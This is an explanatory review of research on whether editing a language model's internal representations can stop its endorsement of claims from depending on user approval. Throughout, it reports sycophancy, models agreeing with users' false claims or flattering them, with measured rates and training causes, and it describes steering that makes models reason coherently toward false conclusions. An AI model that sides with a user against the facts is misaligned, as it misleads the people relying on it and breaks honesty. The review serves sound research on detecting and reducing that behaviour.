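# Can truthfulness be made invariant to approval by editing model representations?

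## How truth and approval signals are found and changed inside a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies train these models first on large bodies of text and then on people's judgments of their answers. The resulting chat models have a well-documented fault called sycophancy, which means they agree with users or flatter them when the facts don't warrant it. Some researchers hope to correct this by editing the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, so that its endorsement of a claim no longer depends on whether anybody likes the claim.

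Tests of sycophancy vary the user's stance and hold the question fixed, because a truthful model and a sycophantic one can give the same answer when the user is right. If a user writes "I think the Earth is round" and asks whether the model agrees, both models agree. If the user writes "I think the Earth is flat" instead, the truthful model disagrees and the sycophantic model still agrees. *Pander Score* (2026) has a series of flat-Earth messages that range from a request to debunk the myth to an unqualified assertion that it is true.

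A user's stated view can have a large effect on a model's answer even when the model plainly has the right one. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), nearly all the models rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, but they tended to accept it once the prompt said that the user agreed with it. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven small open models were given multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong guess, and they picked that guess 63.7% of the time on average. Newer models still do this, at rates that depend heavily on wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about images. When the user's wrong claim was given in the paper's "statement" wording, GPT-5.4-Mini gave sycophantic answers 79% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 31%. With the "conviction" wording, the rates were 18% and 10%.

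### Hidden states, layers and heads

A model turns each token of the flat-Earth message into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up in many of these experiments, has 32 of them. The vector the model holds for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer does two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Each adds to it, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, set out, with LN for a rescaling step:

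h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, so a researcher can also add or subtract a vector, and the later layers will compute from the altered sum. Attention in each layer has several heads, which differ in which earlier tokens they draw on and what they copy from them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token. So any information that makes the model answer "Yes" to the flat-Earth user must reach that hidden state.

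In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's opinion affects the hidden state of the final token. They collected science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion but incorrectly when the user names a wrong option. They then used activation patching, copying the final token's hidden state at one layer from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the right answer returned. The right answer began to return at around layer 12. In a control with no opinion, where they swapped the labels on two answer options, patching did almost nothing before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and it biases the retrieval.

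A small set of early attention heads carries most of the signal from a stated opinion. When Chen and colleagues switched those heads off, most of the sycophancy went away and accuracy on plain questions barely changed, though in the Mistral and Gemma models the signal was spread across more heads. The effect of asking "Are you sure?", which names no preferred answer, depended on entirely different heads. These results suggest that editing could remove the influence of a stated opinion, but that a single edit may not cover every form of pressure.

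### Finding a direction

Most editing methods work on directions instead of attention heads. A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which a concept varies. To look for a truth direction, a researcher runs the model on many statements known to be true or false, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat," and records the hidden state at the end of each.

The simplest way to find a truth direction w is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones: w = μ_true − μ_false. Another way is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that learns a weight for each coordinate of the hidden state h so that the score w·h is high for true statements and low for false ones. Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the line along which the hidden states vary most, called the first principal component, and the researcher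 then has to check what that line corresponds to. The method finds the concept of interest only if that concept is the main thing that differs across the sample.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a model could develop a truth direction. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so a model that separates the two predicts the next words better. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and only later came to separate true from false along a line.

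The usual metric for a direction is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The difference of means and the best linear probe can give different directions for truth, as a made-up example with two coordinates shows. Suppose truth raises the first coordinate by one unit and leaves the second alone, and both coordinates carry noise of the same size, say from the length of the statement, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best linear probe points along (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. This makes the probe much better at detecting truth. But adding (1, −0.9) to a hidden state to make a statement "more true" also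 changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to truth, almost as much as the first.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Probing reads a concept without changing the model. Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to the hidden state h while the model runs, h → h + αw, where α sets the strength and sign. Directional ablation removes the hidden state's component along one direction, h → h − (w·h)w, where w has length one. Concept erasure, which includes null-space projection, transforms the hidden states so that a chosen kind of probe can no longer recover the concept at all.

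High probe accuracy is weak evidence that any of these interventions will work. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared truth directions by adding them to the hidden states of false statements and measuring how far the model moved toward calling those statements true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements as if they were true. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions derived from statements about cities, a trained probe's direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the size of the gap varies between models.

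Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made the comparison more carefully. They built a continuous family of directions running from a probe to the difference of means, and compared steering effects at an equal disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. When steering truthfulness, however, the best probe had 21–64% of the effect of the difference of means. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, though some direction further along the family did better.

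Removing what a truth probe detects may have little effect on a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of learned components, called features. Of the 100 features that aligned best with a truth probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing the features common to both rankings flipped the answer on 13–27% of statements. Removing the same number of features found only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

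The flips did not make the model more accurate. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from True to False and 4 went the other way. Tiwari and colleagues had told the model to answer deceptively, unlike in the flat-Earth example, but the same problem can arise there. An edit can change whether the model agrees with a statement merely by making it more likely to say "no", both to users who believe the Earth is round and to those who believe it is flat.

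Success at steering does not guarantee success at removal either. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase language identity, presumably because the models also represent it elsewhere. Some directions also steer well even though a standard readout finds nothing in them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a vector that made a Llama model name countries' capitals with 88% accuracy, while the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to intermediate hidden states, ranked the right answer in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time. A trained probe might have done better, but a readout that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a concept is absent.

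### Three approval signals

So far "approval" has covered several things that an editor would have to find separately.

One is the claim's valence, or how positive or negative its content is. "Most cancers are now curable" is pleasant to hear, regardless of whether it is true or whether the user has said anything about it. The flat-Earth claim has hardly any valence, so an edit aimed at valence might have no effect on it.

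The user's stated opinion is the signal that separates the two flat-Earth conversations. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" drew more agreement than "they believe", by 13.6% on average, while a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. Credentials may affect newer models more. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, single-turn appeals to authority produced sycophantic answers more often than plain statements of belief in GPT-5.4-Mini (51% against 30%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (52% against 36%).

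A model can praise a user without agreeing with a false claim. For example, it can tell the flat-Earth user "What a thoughtful question!" and then say that the Earth is round. Such praise reflects an expectation of reward, which is whatever in the hidden states marks an answer as one that people will rate highly.

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions inside the model for three behaviors: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and praise of the user. They used only questions the model answers correctly without pressure from the user. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed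 nearly at right angles to both throughout, and steering along any one of the three directions mostly didn't change the other two behaviors.

The result for praise looks solid. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret because, by definition, they differ in whether the user's claim is true. A direction that separates them could be a truth direction measured only on answers that agree with the user, rather than a separate "sycophancy" direction that someone could delete while leaving the model's representation of truth intact.

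### Why ratings can reward agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and the chat model then trains to score well with that reward model. If raters lean toward answers that side with the user, the reward model can learn the lean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this matters. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the reward, and let β be how hard training pushes. For light training, the change in the rate of endorsement is approximately

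β · Cov(A, r),

with the covariance taken over the answers the model would have given before. This is positive exactly when endorsing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. It is also close to zero if the model almost never endorses the belief to begin with, so a model that firmly rejects a flat Earth gives training little to amplify.

To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts in which the user was mistaken. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers drew several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

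Human raters seem to have only a modest preference for validation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three public datasets of human choices. Raters preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margins were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral claims, raters favored validation by 23.4 points in one dataset but disfavored it by 2.3 points in another. It is therefore too strong to say simply that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a subtler risk, that a model rewarded mostly for affirming true claims may still learn a general link between agreement and reward.

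Product feedback can add to the pressure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

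If training ties truth and approval together, the tie may show up in the model's hidden states. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (October 2025) reported that it does, as a single axis for both "good" and "true". They proposed using representational editing to decouple that axis from the model's knowledge, so that the model can reason coherently instead of fitting its reasoning to its own verdict, but they did not test this. Their interventions add a multiple of the axis to the hidden states, which pushes the model toward or away from assent. Decoupling would have to change the answer to the flat-Earth user without changing the answer to the round-Earth user.

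## What invariance to approval requires

"Invariant to approval" can mean several things, and an edit can achieve one without the others. Let T be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Let A be 1 for a liked claim, such as one the user endorses, and 0 for a disliked one. Let H be the model's hidden state after the edit.

### Three definitions

Full independence, written H ⊥ A, requires hidden states to have the same distribution for liked claims as for disliked ones. No probe of any kind could then tell from H whether a claim is liked. This sounds like what an editor wants, but it forbids too much. Suppose that 80% of the liked claims in some sample are true, and only 30% of the disliked ones. Anyone who knows whether a claim is true can then make a decent guess at whether it is liked, without looking at the model at all. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, who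 study how to erase sensitive attributes from the vectors that image models produce, call this imputation. They show that guessing this way has an AUROC of 1/2 + β/2, where β is the difference between the two percentages, so here it is 0.75. A hidden state that recorded truth perfectly and nothing else would allow the same guess, and full independence therefore rules it out. (He and colleagues prove a more general conflict between erasing a concept overall and erasing it at a fixed truth value.)

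Full independence also permits representations that make a model's answers depend on approval. In an example from the same paper, T and A are independent coin flips, and H is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. H is then 1 half the time for liked claims and half the time for disliked ones, so on its own it carries no information about approval. But a model that assents exactly when H is 1 will endorse every disliked truth and every liked falsehood, so among claims with the same truth value, its answer depends only on approval.

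Independence given truth, written H ⊥ A | T, requires H to be independent of A among true claims and, separately, among false ones. H may record truth and whatever truth implies about approval, but it may not carry any further information about approval, called conditional leakage. The coin-flip model fails this condition. If H meets it, a model that computes its answers from H alone will assent to liked and disliked truths at the same rate, and likewise for falsehoods.

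Work on algorithmic fairness uses the same two conditions, with a person's group in place of approval. For a lender, full independence ("demographic parity") means lending to each group at the same rate. Independence given truth ("equalized odds") means that people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group, and so do people who wouldn't.

Counterfactual invariance is a condition on the answer and not on H. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it as

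f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all a and a′,

where f is the model's answer and X(a) is the input as it would have been with approval set to a and everything else left alone. In the flat-Earth conversation, the model must give the same verdict on the Earth's shape whichever view the user states. H can still carry plenty of information about approval. The model could use it to phrase a correction kindly, for example, as long as the verdict stays put.

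The independence conditions compare groups of claims, and equal group averages can hide many changed answers. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, note that a yes-or-no answer can respond to a yes-or-no variable in only four ways: always "no", always "yes", following the variable, or going against it. Suppose a model assents to 90% of true claims when users like them and to 90% when users dislike them. Approval might affect none of its answers, or 10% of the answers might follow approval and another 10% go against it, so that one answer in five changes whenever approval does. With assent rates of 50%, every answer could change. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions alone never guarantee that any particular share of answers is unaffected.

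*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives an example of the same thing in ordinary language. A reviewer can praise a meal by calling it delicious or by writing that it wasn't disappointing, and can criticize it by calling it disappointing or by writing that it wasn't delicious. If all four forms are equally common, the adjective alone carries no information about the reviewer's opinion, even though swapping the adjective in a review reverses the opinion.

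The approval signal determines which definition a researcher can test. If the signal is a stated opinion, the researcher can test counterfactual invariance by writing both versions of the prompt and running the model on each. In ordinary datasets each text exists in only one version, and Veitch and colleagues say counterfactual invariance is impossible to check there. Valence is closer to the ordinary case, because nobody can make "Most cancers are now curable" unpleasant without turning it into a different claim, possibly with a different truth value. The researcher therefore has to compare different claims with the same truth value, which tests only independence given truth.

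Veitch and colleagues' analysis supports that fallback when truth and approval both shape the text, as when a researcher picks a truth value and a valence and then writes a statement to fit, but not for all data. If the text shapes the label instead, as when the wording of a product review affects how many "helpful" votes it gets, counterfactual invariance can imply full independence. In both cases the independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance.

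### Why invariance is not enough

A model that answers "no" to every claim is perfectly invariant to approval but useless, and some theory suggests that exact invariance often leads to such models. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an answer that is invariant to a variable can depend only on inputs which that variable doesn't affect. If approval affects every input, only constant answers remain. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, similarly found that when groups differ in their base rates, only a predictor that is perfect or always gives the same answer can satisfy several reasonable measures of fairness at once. These results don't rule out editing a model so that its answers depend only slightly on approval. Veitch and colleagues report that penalizing violations of the independence conditions during training worked well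 for text classifiers.

A test therefore has to measure sensitivity to truth as well as to approval. The first column of this table gives made-up assent rates for a model before any edit, and the other columns show three ways an edit could change them.

| | Original | Always "no" | More reluctant | Approval removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked truth | 0.98 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Disliked truth | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
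| Liked falsehood | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Disliked falsehood | 0.05 | 0 | below 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Approval gap, true claims | 0.18 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Approval gap, false claims | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Truth gap, liked claims | 0.58 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Truth gap, disliked claims | 0.75 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

The approval gap is the difference in assent between liked and disliked claims with the same truth value. For the original model, it is 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 among truths and 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 among falsehoods. The truth gap is the difference in assent between true and false claims that are equally liked. For the original model, it is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 among liked claims and 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 among disliked ones. The always-"no" model has no approval gap, but it has no truth gap either. With equal numbers of claims in the four cells, the original model is right 83% of the time and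 the always-"no" model is right 50% of the time.

In the original model, approval adds about 2.5 to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, whether a claim is true or false, and truth adds about 4.3 whether or not the claim is liked. Approval seems to sway the model more when a claim is false, mostly because of the probability scale. A model would show this additive pattern if truth and approval both pushed it along one axis, as Lu and colleagues propose, and it assented past some threshold.

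Now suppose an edit only raises the threshold for assent, subtracting 2.5 from the log-odds of accepting each claim and leaving the effect of approval on the log-odds unchanged (the "more reluctant" column). Assent to liked falsehoods drops from 0.40 to 0.05, so on a test made up of users' mistaken beliefs, the edit appears to nearly eliminate the problem. But the model now accepts only a quarter of disliked truths, and the approval gap among truths has tripled.

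The last column shows the results of removing only approval's contribution, which puts liked and disliked claims at the midpoint on the log-odds scale. Overall accuracy rises to about 89%, but the model also accepts more disliked falsehoods (0.16, up from 0.05), because dislike had been helping it reject them.

### When a user's opinion is evidence

A serious objection to the goal itself is that a user's opinion can be evidence. *Pander Score* gives the example of a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis. The patient is not being sycophantic, and a model that ignored the doctor would be making a mistake.

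Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule as the standard for how far a model should move. For a claim X and new evidence E,

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))].

Say a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having pneumonia, and a doctor who has examined the patient says it is pneumonia. If doctors say this in 90% of cases with pneumonia and 10% of cases without it, the model should move to 79%. If it hears the same from a worried relative, who would say so in 60% of cases with pneumonia and 50% of those without, it should move only to 34%. (The numbers are made up.)

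Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, take the objection further, arguing that much of models' tendency to follow a user's false claims has little to do with approval. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) by adding a claim in favor of a wrong option to questions that each model had answered correctly. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it was simply the user's belief. They also followed it more often when the source's stated track record was better. It made little difference whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please anyone. Still, an unsupported claim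 had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

Atwell and colleagues measured that extra influence. They asked models for probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion attributed to a named third person, then with the same opinion attributed to the user. In GPT-4o-mini, the third person's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added another 0.08. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the third person's opinion lowered the log-odds by 0.08, and attributing it to the user added 0.62, which nearly doubles the odds. The questions were about how a conversation would end and whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable. Users have no obvious inside knowledge of these matters, so the extra shift is hard to justify as a response to evidence. It would be easier to justify if users were reporting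 their own symptoms.

One reply to the objection is to narrow what counts as approval. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, separate pressure from evidence. A user who explains how a drug moves through the body is giving evidence, and one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. Let π be the model's distribution over answers, Q a question, P some pressure, ∅ its absence, and C and C′ two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. Mohsin and colleagues then define two properties:

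- Pressure independence: π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q). With the evidence fixed, pressure changes nothing.
- Evidence responsiveness: π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q). With the pressure fixed, changing the evidence changes the answer.

A stubborn model and a model that always answers "no" are both independent of pressure but unresponsive to evidence. Mohsin and colleagues built a training reward on this distinction. It compares each answer under pressure with the model's answer to the same evidence without pressure, so a model can't score well by simply keeping its answer when the evidence changes.

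One practical worry is that a model that resists users' suggestions may also stubbornly reject reliable information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. In small open models, deferring to users and deferring to trustworthy sources partly depend on the same weights.

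The definitions have weak points. Evidence responsiveness only requires the two answers to differ, so a model that moved away from the evidence would pass. Mohsin and colleagues count every appeal to authority as pressure, but a real doctor's opinion about a patient is evidence even without the reasoning behind it. How strong that evidence is depends on what the model already knows and whether the credential is believable. For the shape of the Earth, no user's opinion should move the model noticeably. *Pander Score* sticks to questions of this sort, where users are unlikely to know anything relevant that the model doesn't, and screens out prompts that bring in new evidence. Strict invariance is the right goal there. Elsewhere an opinion should affect the answer only as much as it merits as evidence, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad leave open how much weight signals such as claimed expertise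 should get.

### What an edit has to achieve

A successful edit would meet these criteria:

1. On claims where the user's stance adds no evidence, the approval gap is close to zero among true claims and also among false ones. Where researchers can run both versions of a prompt, they should count the individual answers that change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.
2. The truth gap is at least as large as before the edit, for liked and disliked claims alike. The always-"no" model fails here, and so does the more reluctant one.
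3. Evidence still moves the model's answers in the direction it supports, and by about the right amount, even when the user is pushing the other way. Average error is a poor check on this. When GPT-4o-mini had moved too little on the evidence, Atwell and colleagues found that adding an agreeing user's opinion reduced its error, simply because the push happened to go the right way.
4. The improvement carries over to claims, wordings and approval signals that played no part in building the edit. *Pander Score* shows how easily invariance can fail to carry over. It measures how far a model's expressed belief moves with the user's on the log-odds scale, with 100 meaning that it moves just as far. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1 when users discussed a claim and 19 when they assigned a task that took the claim for granted.
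5. If the editor says that approval is gone from the hidden states, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover it among claims with the same truth value. An edit could make answers invariant without meeting this criterion, but whatever approval information remains in H could still affect answers to prompts that nobody tested.

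## Whether truth and approval have separate directions

An edit can remove approval and keep truth only if the model's representations of the two are distinct enough to separate. Lu and colleagues reported a single axis for "good" and "true", which is the main evidence that they are not. Other researchers have found truth, agreement and praise along different directions, sometimes in the same models.

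### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu and colleagues started by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers, statements of opinion rather than fact, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asking it to answer A for support or B for oppose. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer, and computed the first principal component of these states over 134 statements, about half of which the model supported.

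Lu and colleagues called the resulting line the judgment axis. At layer 28 it accounted for 26.3% of the variance in the hidden states, and a statement's position on it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. They chose layer 28 because the axis there changed least when the model rated each statement from 0 to 9 instead of answering A or B. The two versions of the axis had a similarity of 0.761.

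They then found two more axes in the same way. For valence, the model classified 80 words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. The words' positions on this axis and on the judgment axis had a correlation of 0.964. For truth, the model classified simple statements about the alphabet ("'a' comes before 'b'") as right or wrong, and the correlation with the judgment axis was 0.995. With sums instead of letters, it was 0.988.

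Steering gave causal evidence that the judgment axis affects the model's evaluations. Steering along the axis changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, even though the axis was derived only from value statements. In another test, the model chose between two words without being asked a question. Steering pushed it toward the positive word in pairs like "correct" and "incorrect" (a slope of 0.795) but had no significant effect on neutral pairs like "banana" and "apple" (0.03), so it didn't just disrupt any choice between two words.

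Steering affected the model's reasoning when it was asked to reason before answering. When Lu and colleagues steered it to accept the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it could write that "i" comes before "h" and draw the matching conclusion. They call this a coherent hallucination because the reasoning supports the answer but relies on a false premise. Asked whether toads are frogs, the model emphasized their differences when steered toward "no" and their shared classification when steered toward "yes". Another test asked the model to critically evaluate 30 statements, including the flat-Earth claim. Steering toward assent made both its reasoning and its conclusions more favorable to the statements. At the strongest setting, the reasoning was still sound in 66.7% of cases when steered toward rejection and 36.7% when steered toward assent.

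Some published examples are less clear-cut. With moderate steering, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that "h" comes before "i" but still accepted the claim about "ice" and "house". Even without steering, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote that "i" comes before "h".

Lu and colleagues repeated the work in eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every model had a stable judgment axis, between 42% and 74% of the way through its layers. In all eight, steering along this axis changed value judgments and sentiment ratings and made coherent hallucinations on factual questions more likely. The alphabet reasoning test covered only four models, because the others got fewer than 80% of the questions right without steering. Correlations with the valence axis ranged from 0.861 to 0.993, and those with the truth axis from 0.741 (Llama-3.1-8B)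 to 0.999.

According to the paper, the axis is probably the main linear part of a more complicated structure, and the second principal component seems to track how strong a judgment is. The paper tested only instruction-tuned models, so its results can't show whether the axis comes from pretraining or from later training on human feedback. The axis probably also matters little in tasks such as computing 3 + 8, where the model has nothing to endorse or reject.

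The results are also limited as evidence about sycophancy because none of the prompts contains a user's opinion. In these experiments, "good" means a word with positive valence or a policy that the model itself supports. The results are therefore relevant to valence, but provide little evidence about stated opinions or the expectation of reward.

### What a correlation of 0.995 means

Positions on two axes can be almost perfectly correlated even if the axes are perpendicular. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and T is 1 or −1 equally often, with

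h = T(1, 1) + (ε₁, ε₂),

where the two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 0.01. Call the first coordinate one axis and the second coordinate the other. The correlation between positions on them is

Var(T) / (Var(T) + 0.01) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99.

The coordinates agree because everything in this sample that raises one also raises the other. Deleting the first coordinate would still leave T easy to read from the second.

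Something similar could have happened with the alphabet statements. They differed mainly in whether the model was about to answer "right" or "wrong", so their positions along any two directions that respond to the coming answer would be highly correlated. Separating truth from valence requires a sample in which the two vary independently, and statements like "'a' comes before 'b'" have no valence.

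Lu and colleagues' supplement compares the axes themselves. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the judgment axis had a similarity of 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. Across the eight models the figures were 0.327–0.684 for valence and 0.382–0.804 for truth. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to zero, so this is a lot of overlap, but it falls well short of identity. If the similarity is 0.64, removing the judgment axis from a truth vector of length one leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.64²) ≈ 0.77. (This treats the reported correlation between vectors as a cosine, which is nearly right if their coordinates average about zero.)

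Lu and colleagues got 0.761 from the same value statements with a different answer format, which is a fair benchmark for these numbers. By comparison, 0.640 for a completely different subject looks high. In the smallest Qwen model, the judgment axis was closer to the truth axis (0.804) than to its own 0-to-9 version (0.748). The judgment and truth axes both came from tasks with a one-word choice between two options, so the answer format may account for a good part of what they share.

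Plain similarity can also understate how much two directions have in common. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes for definitions and for empirical facts had a cosine near zero, yet the first classified the second's statements with an AUROC of 0.99. The hidden states varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and a probe's weights in the remaining dimensions lower the cosine without affecting classification. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the hidden states:

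cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

This measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe for one kind of statement would work on another (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the plain cosine). But its formula is the correlation between positions on the two axes, the same statistic behind the 0.964 and the 0.995, and it gives 0.99 for the perpendicular axes in the example. The measure can show whether one probe can stand in for another on hidden states like those in the sample, but not what would remain after deleting one of the directions, because the edit breaks the correlation it depends on.

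Lu and colleagues' steering results are better evidence that valence and truth are connected. If steering along an axis found from value statements changes answers about facts, then later layers must use something along that axis to compute those answers. But if the later layers in the example simply add the two coordinates, changing either one would change the answer, even though the two are perpendicular. Steering therefore shows that valence and truth affect the answer through shared later computation, but not whether they have separate directions before that point.

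### Goodness, truth or just "yes"

In each task that Lu and colleagues used to find an axis, the favorable answer ("support", "positive" or "right") was also the affirmative one and the one the prompt named first. The axis might therefore encode a leaning toward "yes", or toward the first option, with no special connection to goodness.

The axis can't be a preference for the letter A, because the main task used the letters M and N and other versions used a scale from 0 to 9. However, none of the published prompts swaps the letters so that A means "oppose".

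The choice between two words is a better control, because it gives the model nothing to affirm. The researchers also balanced the order of the options, so a preference for the first option is an unlikely explanation. A preference for affirmation over negation is harder to rule out, because several of the positive words express endorsement, such as "true" and "support", and about 30 of the 80 negative words have a negating prefix, as in "invalid" or "unfair". None of the neutral words has one. Lu and colleagues report one slope for all the valenced pairs. A separate slope for pairs like "kind" and "cruel" would be better evidence about goodness.

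The study also tested whether the axis follows the truth or the model's own answers. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, position on the axis predicted the model's answers about the alphabet with an AUROC of 0.999, but the correct answers with only 0.719. The axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones in seven of the eight models, so the paper uses the term "assent" rather than "truth". The exception was the 72-billion-parameter model, where the axis ranked true statements above false ones almost perfectly (0.999), although the model answered only 78% of the questions correctly. Mistral-7B answered 51% correctly, no better than guessing, yet its axis separated true from false at 0.887. In these two models, the axis seems to carry good information about truth, but the threshold for saying "right" seems to be in the wrong place. That would be hard to explain if the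 axis recorded only the word the model was about to produce.

All the alphabet statements were affirmative, which could also matter. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. That would happen if the early layers represented only whether the city and the country go together, and had not yet incorporated the "not".

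In later layers, the dominant truth direction is one that works for both affirmative and negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12 this direction explained about as much of the truth-related variance as the one that reverses under negation. Lu and colleagues took their Llama axis from layer 13, close to that crossover, and Llama is also the model in which the judgment and truth axes had their lowest correlation (0.741). This suggests that layer 13 may have been too early, though one case can't establish a link between the layer and the low correlation.

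A more direct test would be to ask "Is it false that 'a' comes before 'b'?", where the correct answer is "no" even though the statement is true. Compared with the ordinary question, the reading on an assent axis would flip, but the reading on a truth axis would stay the same. Goodness also needs to be split up, because *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that valence does not generally explain why a sentence's moral content affects models' ratings of unrelated qualities.

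### Truth probes that miss sycophancy

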